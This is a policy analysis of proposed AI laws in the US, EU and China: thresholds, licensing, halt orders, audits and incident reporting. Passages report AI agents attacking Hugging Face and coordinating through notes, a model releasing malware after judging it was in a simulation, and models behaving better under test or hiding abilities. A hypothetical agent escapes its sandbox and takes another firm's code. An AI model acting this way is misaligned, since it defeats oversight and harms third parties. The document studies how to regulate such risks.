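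Whether a rule measures revenue or spending can determine whether it covers a new laboratory with rich investors and no product. Such a laboratory could train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP while earning nothing. The federal draft would not cover it, because the draft has a $50 million revenue floor. Anthropic's test would cover it once it spent more than $1 billion on research and development.

Anthropic has since given members of Congress a draft bill based on its framework. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected in October that the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He is probably right if the threshold is the only test. But the June framework also included financial tests, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes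 Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary. If the bill keeps them, a start-up with $20 million in revenue and a modest research budget would remain exempt however much computation it used.

### A small distiller and a secretive laboratory

Imagine a firm with 20 employees and $5 million in revenue. It collects a trillion tokens of answers from a leading model, trains the 8-billion-weight model described above on them and publishes the weights. The small model is nearly as good as the large one at finding flaws in software.

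Rules on use would apply to a bank that built the model into its lending software, but would do little to stop a criminal who downloaded it. The model would fall far below the compute thresholds for the most capable models. It would also fall outside every revenue or spending test in the table except Jayapal's charter, which would require thousands of harmless firms to apply as well. A rule based on the model's abilities could cover it. The Commission can designate such a model, but somebody would first have to notice what it could do, and by then the weights might be on thousands of computers.

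Rules for large developers could still help indirectly. A company that hosts a leading model can look for customers who collect answers on this scale and cut off their access. Anthropic's framework would require developers to have channels for reporting such attempts to a government agency. But if the original model is open-weight, the small firm can run it on its own machines, where nobody else will see the requests.

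A laboratory that spends $3 billion a year on AI research might train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, discover that the model can break into well-defended networks, and keep it for its own staff, who use it to write code and design the next model. Rules on use would hardly apply, because AI research is not regulated in the way that medicine is, though they would apply if the laboratory used the model to trade shares.

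A rule on the model can cover incidents before release only if it applies to unreleased models. The EU's definition excludes research models not yet on the market. The AI Kill Switch Act covers systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing. Its sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. However, the bill might not have covered that attack, which involved an unreleased model and began in a test.

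A compute threshold would cover this laboratory once its training run was large enough, provided that the duties began then. The federal draft, like the state laws it follows, would require large developers to address internal use in their safety frameworks. A revenue test might still exempt a laboratory that sells nothing, and a compute threshold might miss a later internal model that gained its abilities through efficient reinforcement learning. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover the laboratory in either case, including any smaller models it built and its precautions against theft. The developer is the best of the four targets for this case but nearly the worst for the distiller. A legislature worried about both would need a spending test for large laboratories, a power to designate dangerous models from small firms, and enough technical staff to find those models.

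## Permission before release and the power to stop a model

Besides covering the right developers, a law must specify what an authority may do about them. The two strongest options are to require official approval before a model is released and to give the authority an emergency power to halt a model already in use.

Registration is weaker than advance permission because a developer only has to tell the authority who it is and what it is releasing before going ahead. An emergency power leaves the activity lawful until the authority intervenes. If the authority does nothing for six months, a model that needs advance permission stays unreleased, while customers can use one that is subject only to registration or an emergency power.

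Requiring permission before release also puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has to show that its model is safe enough. An official who wants to halt a model usually has to show that it is dangerous. When the evidence is poor, as it is for biological weapons, whoever has the burden of proof will often lose.

### Reactor licensing in the United States

The closest precedent for advance permission is the licensing of nuclear power stations. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors and told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to both encourage and regulate the industry. A company needed one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it.

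The two jobs soon came into conflict. In 1956 the AEC allowed a company to start building the Fermi 1 reactor, about 30 miles from Detroit, although its own expert committee had found too little evidence that the reactor could run safely there. The AEC at first kept this advice from the public. It argued that it would check safety again before the reactor started, and the Supreme Court accepted this in 1961. But a licence is much harder to refuse once the reactor is finished, because refusal means writing off the cost of building it. Part of Fermi 1's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody outside the plant was harmed.

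Congress split the AEC in 1974. Its research and promotion went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy, and its licensing went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Many staff kept doing the same work, and in 1979 a presidential commission found that the AEC's promotional attitude still influenced the NRC.

An applicant has to satisfy the NRC that its reactor will be safe. In 1986 the NRC also put numbers on its aims. For people living near a plant, the risk of a quick death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents, and it set a similar limit for cancer. Engineers often work with a more practical target, which is serious damage to a reactor's core no more than once in 10,000 years of operation. For 100 reactors running for 40 years, the expected number of such accidents is

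100 × 40 × (1 / 10,000) = 0.4

which means roughly a one-in-three chance of at least one. The NRC uses its goals to guide its rules and does not treat them as a pass mark for each plant.

Hatz reports a proposal to apply this approach to AI under the name "affirmative safety", which would require developers to show that certain risks stay below limits set in advance. Reactor engineers can estimate risk from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable figures for the ways a foundation model might fail. If developers must prove that a model meets the limits when nobody knows how to do so, a strict regulator will approve nothing and a lenient one will accept any well-written report.

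A licence is also weak evidence that a company will run its plant well. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania, in a reactor that the NRC had licensed little more than a year earlier. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water. About half of the reactor's core melted, though little radiation escaped. A valve had stuck in the same way at a plant in Ohio in 1977, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators in Pennsylvania.

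The industry responded that December by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends teams that include staff from other plants to inspect each power station, and it tells chief executives privately how their plants compare. The average American reactor produced about 56% of its maximum output in 1980 and about 90% in the 2000s. Other changes contributed to the increase, and output measures reliability more than safety, but the increase is consistent with plants being better run.

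INPO had advantages that a similar body for AI would lack. Most utilities had local monopolies, so they could share their mistakes without losing customers to each other. They also knew that another accident anywhere could close all their plants, and the NRC could punish a utility that ignored INPO's advice. AI developers may fear a shared disaster too, but they compete fiercely for customers.

### Whether licensing stopped reactor building

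Opponents of AI licensing often blame licensing for the decline of nuclear power. Utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, then ordered no more for about 30 years.

Orders for new reactors had collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident, so the many new rules that followed it can't have caused the collapse. American electricity demand grew by about 7% a year until 1973 and then by less than half that rate, so utilities needed fewer new power stations of any kind and cancelled coal plants too.

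Licensing harmed plants already under construction much more. After the accident, the NRC required changes to half-built reactors, so contractors had to redo finished work. The cost of a delay also depends on interest rates. A utility with $2 billion invested in an unfinished plant pays $100 million in interest for a year's delay at 5%, roughly the rate in the mid-1960s, and $300 million at 15%, roughly the rate in the early 1980s. Licensing therefore probably explains a good part of why reactors became slower and more expensive to build, but much less of why utilities stopped ordering them.

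### What a test can and cannot catch

How much a permission requirement reduces risk depends on how well the regulator's test distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones. Suppose that developers submit 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous, and that the test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. The regulator blocks 8 dangerous models and 9 safe ones, and approves the other 83. Two of those, or about 2.4%, are dangerous, compared with 10% of the models submitted.

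This is a big improvement, although more than half of the blocked models are safe. This result depends on models behaving the same way in a test as in use. If they behave better when tested and detection falls to 40%, 6 dangerous models pass and make up about 6.9% of those approved. The test then catches half as many dangerous models but still blocks 9 safe ones.

A regulator would presumably let developers try again. If a developer could submit the same dangerous model three times, and each result were independent, the chance of passing at least once would be

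1 − 0.8³ = 49%

so about 5 of the 10 dangerous models would get through. Real results would not be fully independent, and an honest developer would fix the fault before returning. But a regulator should at least ask what has changed since the last attempt.

Anthropic's own incidents suggest that tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is in use, since Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software after deciding that it was in a simulation. A model that had learned to hide its abilities would instead look safer than it is. In both cases, the result depends partly on whether the model believes it is being tested.

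### Testing before release in China and the United States

China's "filing" system for generative AI works in practice more like advance permission than registration. Interim rules that took effect in August 2023 cover companies that offer the Chinese public generative AI services that could influence public opinion. Such a company must assess the security of its service and file the result with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Local and national officials examine the service, and the company normally waits for their acceptance before launching it. By the end of 2024 they had accepted 302 services. An app that uses a model already on file goes through a simpler local procedure.

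A Chinese technical standard from February 2024 requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of harmless ones. Most of the standard concerns what a model may say, including about politics, so passing provides little assurance about hacking or loss of control. China's interim rules also exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public. Chinese companies have released many of the best open-weight models under this system, so it has not prevented progress, though nobody knows what they would have built without it.

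In 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill that would make testing compulsory for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The developer would have to give the Department of Energy the model's code, training data and weights on request, and could not release the model, even openly, unless the developer complied. As the article describes it, the bill would require developers to take part in the tests but would not require their models to pass. Within 360 days, however, the department would have to recommend a permanent system, which could include licences.

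The department has the supercomputers and security expertise for the job, but it also inherited the AEC's promotional role. The penalty for breaking the rules would be at least $1 million a day, which Biometric Update considers enough to hurt even the largest companies. That seems doubtful if officials impose only the minimum, since a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day.

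President Trump's executive order of June 2026 is much weaker on paper. It asks developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, and it rules out compulsory licensing. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) notes that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), some industry officials had wanted 14. The order partly builds on existing practice. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to submit models for government testing, and The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had since done the same.

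Participation may be less voluntary than the order suggests. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that the review ran informally for its first eight weeks, without published criteria, and that developers probably complied because resisting would have been worse for them. She notes that an export-control order shut down Anthropic's leading models for 19 days in the same period. The shutdown relied on a separate legal power, so it doesn't prove that the review is compulsory, but developers will remember it when they decide whether to volunteer.

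De Mooy suggests that the government publish the thresholds that trigger a review and keep only its tests secret. Export rules have worked this way for decades, with published limits on things such as the length of an encryption key. A columnist in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* thinks there is little to hide, because nobody can yet certify a model as safe. He sees the real purpose as giving the government a head start on new cyber abilities, for attack as well as defence. Even if the columnist is right, De Mooy's suggestion would still help developers know in advance whether the government wants to see their models.

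Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that the director of the National Security Agency, not a civilian regulator, decides which models the review covers. This creates a conflict of interest rather like the AEC's, because the agency both protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones, and a flaw that a model discovers is useful for breaking in only until somebody fixes it.

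### Orders to halt a model

Most of the newer American proposals would let developers release models without permission and let officials intervene later. The most detailed is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

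The Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must come from the model helping with a weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

In an emergency, the Secretary could issue an order lasting up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide, and would have to show that the evidence supports the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. A model could therefore be out of use for 135 days before a new finding was required, and for up to 45 of those days the developer could not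 normally go to court. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), defying an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and no other federal body could restrict a model on these grounds.

Anthropic's draft bill sets a similar threshold of harm but moves the decision to a court. According to Baker Botts, only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. Anthropic has an interest in this arrangement, since Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the same department's export controls had temporarily blocked access to its new models. But it is also harder for a president to pressure a judge than a cabinet secretary. Courts can issue temporary orders within a day in other emergencies, so going to court need not be slow if the department already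 has its evidence.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), another bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require companies to build the means of stopping a model in advance. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown only after an incident. Incidents would include unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage, as well as a model interfering with a lawful shutdown or hiding its actions from a monitoring system. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime or pay up to $20 million a day.

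| Measure | Who decides | What triggers it | Covers a model used only inside the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's filing system | Internet regulator | Launch of a public service | No |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP | For testing only |
| Executive order of June 2026 | The developer, at the government's request | Result of a classified cyber test | No |
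| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Yes |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge | Near-term risk of catastrophic harm | Apparently, since it covers "use" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Incident outside structured testing | No |

Congress has passed none of these bills. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties in mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Any bill that has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in a Democratic-controlled Congress, under a Republican president who can veto it.

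None of these powers would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face once it had begun, because OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents might be responsible until more than a week after it began. Officials could have intervened in June only if somebody had told them about the warning signs. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online essay about the FRONTIER Act, complains that the bill would let the government see a lot but act only on large events. The complaint is somewhat overstated, because the Secretary could act after finding a risk of large damage, without waiting for the damage itself. Still, only a bold official would have predicted a billion dollars of damage from agents that had so far taken over a software store and left each other notes.

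Stopping a model also causes harm. If many banks rely on the same model, an order to shut it down would cause correlated failures. The AI Kill Switch Act addresses this by directing officials to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. These steps work only on hosted models. The FRONTIER Act would extend an order to altered versions of a model and to later models trained largely on its outputs, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act with them. Someone who had already downloaded the weights and was working alone could keep using the model.

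### Capture, delay and the advantage of size

A regulator may come to serve the industry it oversees, as the AEC did, or politicians may use it against companies they dislike. In CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, supports the voluntary review on the whole but fears that so much discretion could let the government "weaponize" it against firms such as Anthropic. He had some reason to worry, since the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and the company was suing to overturn the label, as Tom's Hardware reported in June.

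Written reasons and outside review make both kinds of abuse harder. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to send each order to Congress within three days and publish the final orders. The voluntary review has no comparable public safeguards. Its informality makes it quicker but also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials treated two companies alike.

Delay is a stronger objection for AI than it was for reactors. The NRC first licenses a reactor for 40 years, so an extra year's wait equals 2.5% of that time. If a developer replaces its best model every six months, a 90-day review takes up half of the model's commercial life and a 30-day review takes up a sixth. Developers lose less if they all wait equally long, because none falls behind the others, but they may still lose ground to foreign rivals. Defenders may also have to wait because, according to BGR, the government's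 30 days come before a developer gives the model to other trusted partners, who would use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. A shorter review before those partners get access would remove much of this delay.

Large companies can also afford a review more easily than small ones. A $5 million review would cost 0.01% of annual revenue for a company that earns $50 billion a year, and 10% for one that earns $50 million. OpenAI has called for compulsory testing before release, and The Decoder suspects a commercial motive as well as a concern for safety, since the rule could shut cheap Chinese open-weight models out of the American market. Exempting small developers would answer most of this objection. But the Hawley-Blumenthal threshold depends only on computing power, not on the developer's size, and any exemption could let a small firm release a dangerous model without review.

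All of these powers require capable officials. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another online essay, lists the many duties of the new office in the Commerce Department, which would write rules, license independent verifiers, review incident reports and advise on emergency orders. The NRC has employed well over 2,000 people for decades. An AI office would need far fewer at first, because only a handful of companies train the largest models, but it would have to compete with those companies for experts.

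A review tied to release also comes late. The AEC, the NRC's predecessor, required a permit before anyone poured concrete, but a developer can train a model and use it internally for months before asking to release it. Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased model. The usual objection to an earlier review is that officials can't judge a model that doesn't exist yet, and the AEC had the same trouble with Fermi 1. A law could deal with this by requiring permission in stages. The developer would have to meet modest security requirements before a large training run, and stricter requirements before giving the model internet access or letting its staff rely on it. It would then have to meet the first requirements before spending most of the money.

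## Disclosure, independent audits and incident reports

An authority that approves or halts models depends on information that only the developer has at first. Disclosure rules make the developer publish its safety framework and test results. Audits let outsiders check the developer's records and, in some schemes, its judgement. Incident rules require a prompt report when something goes wrong.

These measures are also meant to change what developers do. Once a company publishes a promise, prosecutors, customers and journalists can compare it with the company's conduct. An engineer who expects an auditor to ask for a test log is more likely to keep one. An early incident report lets officials warn other companies before the same thing happens to them.

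Each instrument also misses something. A developer can disclose only the dangers it looked for. An auditor who checks compliance may find that the company followed a weak plan perfectly. Officials hear about only some incidents:

share reported = P(noticed) × P(recognised as reportable) × P(reported)

Suppose, hypothetically, that a developer notices 60% of incidents, recognises half of those as reportable, and reports 90% of the ones it recognises. Officials then learn of 27% of all incidents. Better monitoring that caught 90% of incidents would raise that share to about 40%, while fines heavy enough to make the developer report every incident it recognises would raise it only to 30%. Heavy fines for late reports may also discourage companies from looking for incidents.

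### Auditing internet platforms in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act is the closest precedent in internet regulation. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Each must assess every year how its service could spread illegal content, harm children or distort elections, and must reduce the risks it finds. It must also pay an outside firm for a yearly audit, publish the report with confidential parts removed, and give approved researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine violators up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

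The platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024. Large accounting firms did most of the audits and found some duties unmet. But the law does not define words such as "reasonable" and "effective", and auditors often measured a platform against its own definitions. Some auditors gave no opinion on duties that the Commission was already investigating.

The platform chooses and pays its auditor. The DSA forbids fees that depend on the result, and it bars firms that have recently sold the platform other services related to the audit. These rules prevent the most obvious ways of buying a favourable audit, but the auditor still has an incentive to please the platform so that it is hired again.

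The Commission imposed its first DSA fine in December 2025, when it ordered X to pay €120 million over misleading verification badges, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers. The fine is good evidence that an authority with its own investigators can punish poor disclosure. It shows very little about the value of audits, which can't have prompted the case because the Commission opened it before any audit report existed. The case also took two years, which is a long time in AI. In January 2026 the Commission began investigating X under the same law over sexualised images made with its Grok tool, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*.

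Researchers are a useful third check on platforms because they can collect posts and advertisements and compare them with the company's claims. But in October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access to public data too difficult. Outsiders have even more difficulty studying a developer's unpublished tests and internal logs. Neither the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models nor the main American bill gives researchers a comparable right to data, so both depend more heavily on the developer, its auditor and the authority.

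### The EU's duties for general-purpose AI models

Every provider of a general-purpose AI model in the EU must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

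The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns these duties into procedures. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Providers that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance, while others must comply in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Under that chapter, a provider writes a safety framework and sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model before release. The initial report on a serious incident is due within 2 days for grave disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. Providers are also expected to use outside evaluators, unless they search for qualified ones and can't find any.

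The AI Office could not enforce any of this until 2 August 2026, and it sent its first requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and the legal news site Mondaq to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents providers and 29 August was a Saturday.

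Some requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. According to Mondaq, others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. This suggests that many providers will put off even the simplest disclosure until somebody asks for it. Some of these companies may not have broken the law, however, since the Act gives providers until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

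In November the Commission put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents. According to a report relayed in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The Commission was asking these fairly basic questions four months after the attack on Hugging Face, which suggests that it had not received a full account through ordinary incident reports.

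If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. The Commission can then demand corrective measures, restrict the model or remove it from the market, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a provider for ignoring a request or giving misleading answers, even though, as Mätzler notes, the AI Office titled its first letters "Simple request for information".

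In an open letter, The Future Society, two other organisations and several researchers urge the EU to use all these steps. They also object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to verify figures such as the computing power used in training. The AI Office does have some independent sources of information. It has set up tools for complaints and whistleblowers, and firms that build on a model can lodge a formal complaint against its provider. But these firms see only the finished product, so the provider's employees are much more likely to know about an incident inside the laboratory.

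### American state laws and the FRONTIER Act

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, includes provisions from both and adds audits.

| | Who has the main duties | What they must publish | Incident deadline | Outside audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and revenue above $500 million | Safety framework, and a report on each new model | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Not required | $1 million per violation |
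| New York RAISE Act | Much the same | Much the same | 72 hours | Not required | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years | The same, plus redacted audit reports | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Yearly, with a second kind for the largest developers | $1 million per violation per day |

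The office of Rep. Trahan names Illinois SB 315, alongside the California and New York laws, as a closely related statute. Utah's HB 286 would have required public safety plans and incident reports within 15 days, but it died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The federal bill would require every developer of a model above the compute threshold, regardless of revenue, to report critical safety incidents and to publish a report when it releases a model. A laboratory with no revenue would have to report a model's escape but would not have to publish a safety framework. The bill lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover smaller models that became equally capable.

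### Two kinds of audit

Large developers would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. The auditor would see unredacted records and interview staff. The auditor and developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee could not depend on the findings. The auditor would catch a company that skipped a test it had promised, but not one whose framework never included the test, although frameworks would have to meet federal minimum requirements.

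The second kind of audit would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to retain an independent verifier, licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to judge whether their precautions are good enough. The verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not ask for a softer report before the government saw it. The developer would have 14 days to say how it will respond to any recommendations, and the verifier would then have another 7 days to say whether that response is adequate.

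California had already considered similar ideas. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, offered developers some protection in court if a state-approved private body certified their models. AB 1405, from the same year, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The federal bill differs from SB 813 mainly in making verification compulsory for the largest companies.

Under the bill, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with $100 billion in expected benefits and a 2% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster would pass, because its expected loss would be $20 billion. It would fail only if the chance of disaster exceeded 10%. A more profitable model could therefore lawfully be more dangerous, and the people it endangers might not be those who benefit. The verifier would also have to estimate the chance of disaster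 without the kind of failure rates that reactor engineers can use.

Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, an organisation that promotes this system, argues that a competitive market of verifiers can improve its methods faster than any statute could. Competition will improve the methods only if verifiers lose more by being lenient than by being strict. Suppose a verifier expects to earn $50 million from a developer over five years, and a harsh report creates a 20% chance of losing the contract. The harsh report has an expected cost of $10 million. If the verifier's licence is worth $200 million, a lenient report costs more than a harsh one only if it creates a greater than 5% chance of losing the licence.

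The bill tries to raise that chance. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. That is a stronger deterrent than the DSA's independence rules. But catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier might operate for many years before one exposed it. Verifiers would not fear losing a client if the government assigned them to developers or if they were paid from a common levy, but the bill provides for neither.

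### Preemption before and after the November elections

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. This displacement of state law by federal law is called preemption. States could still enforce general laws, regulate the firms that use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. Rep. Obernolte's office (2026) presented preemption as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules.

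The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is narrower than earlier federal attempts to limit state AI laws, but it has no expiry date. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, an executive order told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. The June 2026 draft from which the Act grew would have put a three-year freeze on state rules about how developers build models (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). Doug Fiefia, the Republican behind Utah's failed bill, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

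The July bill's timing is also a problem, because it would preempt state laws on enactment but give large developers a year to publish a federal framework and the Under Secretary 180 days to set up a system for incident reports. California's government might stop receiving incident reports six months before the federal government started. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, praised the bill in a statement archived by Capitol Releases, but asked Congress not to preempt state laws until their replacements are ready. Congress could delay preemption by adding one sentence to the bill.

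Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and on 19 November Trahan, the bill's Democratic sponsor, released an outline with "floor preemption", which would override state laws that protect people less than the federal law but keep those that protect them more. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte, the Republican sponsor, had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may proceed without him. At the end of November she had not published the full text.

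A federal floor protects states that want stricter rules, but someone has to decide whether a state law is more protective, an issue that Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises for both sides. A state law might allow 15 days for a report but count near misses, while a federal law allows 72 hours but covers only actual harm. Each is stricter in one respect, so developers and states may litigate for years over which rule applies unless Congress tells courts to compare the laws provision by provision.

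Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, wants one standard for all 50 states. CCIA's chief economist has estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, and only a few of the 131 enacted in 2025 deal with catastrophic risk, so it is little help in working out the cost of a second incident report.

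Schruers gives a better example of conflict, online safety laws that require a company to verify a user's age but restrict the personal information it may collect to do so. A company may be unable to obey both requirements. But these laws mostly protect children, and the July bill leaves child protection to the states. Rules on frontier models tend to overlap rather than conflict. A developer that reports within 72 hours also meets a 15-day deadline, though it may have to fill in several forms and have its lawyers compare different definitions.

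### An agent escapes on a Friday

Suppose that at 6 p.m. on Friday 8 January 2027, engineers at a large American laboratory realise that an agent has left its test environment and copied private code from another company's server. The model behind the agent is already on sale in America and Europe. Nobody is hurt, and nobody has stolen the model's weights.

| Law | Whom the laboratory would tell | Deadline | Would this escape count? |
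|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, under the Code of Practice | AI Office | Wednesday 13 January | Probably, if the breach is serious |
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Saturday 23 January | Perhaps only if the agent deceived the laboratory |
| New York RAISE Act | New AI office in the state's financial regulator | Monday 11 January, 6 p.m. | Doubtful |
| FRONTIER Act, if Congress had passed it and its reporting system were running | Under Secretary of Commerce | Monday 11 January, 6 p.m. | Yes, if it is a "loss of control" |

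The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the reporting deadline. California counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also counts an agent's deception of its developer's monitoring, even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. New York amended its law to follow California's closely, so an escape that meets neither condition may fall outside both laws. The EU's duties might not apply either if the model were an unreleased prototype.

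*Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the FRONTIER Act's four reporting triggers require no injury or other harm, and that the bill's sponsors cut the deadline from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control". A laboratory's lawyers could argue that engineers who shut an agent down within an hour never lost control of it. They could also dispute when the 72 hours began, since the deadline runs from when the laboratory has enough facts for a reasonable belief. If the on-call engineer sees only a strange download on Friday and the team works out what happened at noon on Monday, the report is due on Thursday.

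None of these deadlines requires the laboratory to tell the company whose code the agent took. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have to restrict the report to staff who need it, although state attorneys general who opted in would also receive it. Confidentiality encourages laboratories to be candid and keeps unfixed flaws away from criminals. But a company that has just suffered an intrusion needs the information more urgently than a federal official does, and it would be easy to add a duty to notify identifiable victims at the same time.

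Rep. Trahan's office promoted the bill in July by citing that week's news that an AI system had broken out of its developer's test environment. Under the bill, OpenAI's report on the attack on Hugging Face would have been due on 23 July, three days after the company found evidence that its agents were responsible and ten days after the attack had ended. An earlier report could have done more good. OpenAI discovered on 4 July that agents had taken over its software store. If that counted as a loss of control, officials would have known by 7 July, four days before the attack began. They might still have done nothing, but they could have asked whether the agents were still communicating.

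A laboratory that is still investigating an incident can't write a complete report, and the FRONTIER Act allows it to amend its first one. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a separate House bill, makes this the normal procedure. According to Rep. Moran's office, the developer files an initial report and supplements it as it learns more. Allowing later changes makes short deadlines more reasonable, provided officials don't treat every early mistake as a false statement.

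### Who would check the reports

Companies can comply with many of these rules without serving their purpose. A company may promise in its framework to "consider" outside advice, or redact the only important finding from an audit. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this. Developers must justify their redactions, officials can ask the Under Secretary to review redactions in a verifier's report, and the Under Secretary can demand an extra assessment at any time. The public gets less information, because the bill exempts verifiers' reports held by the government from freedom-of-information requests.

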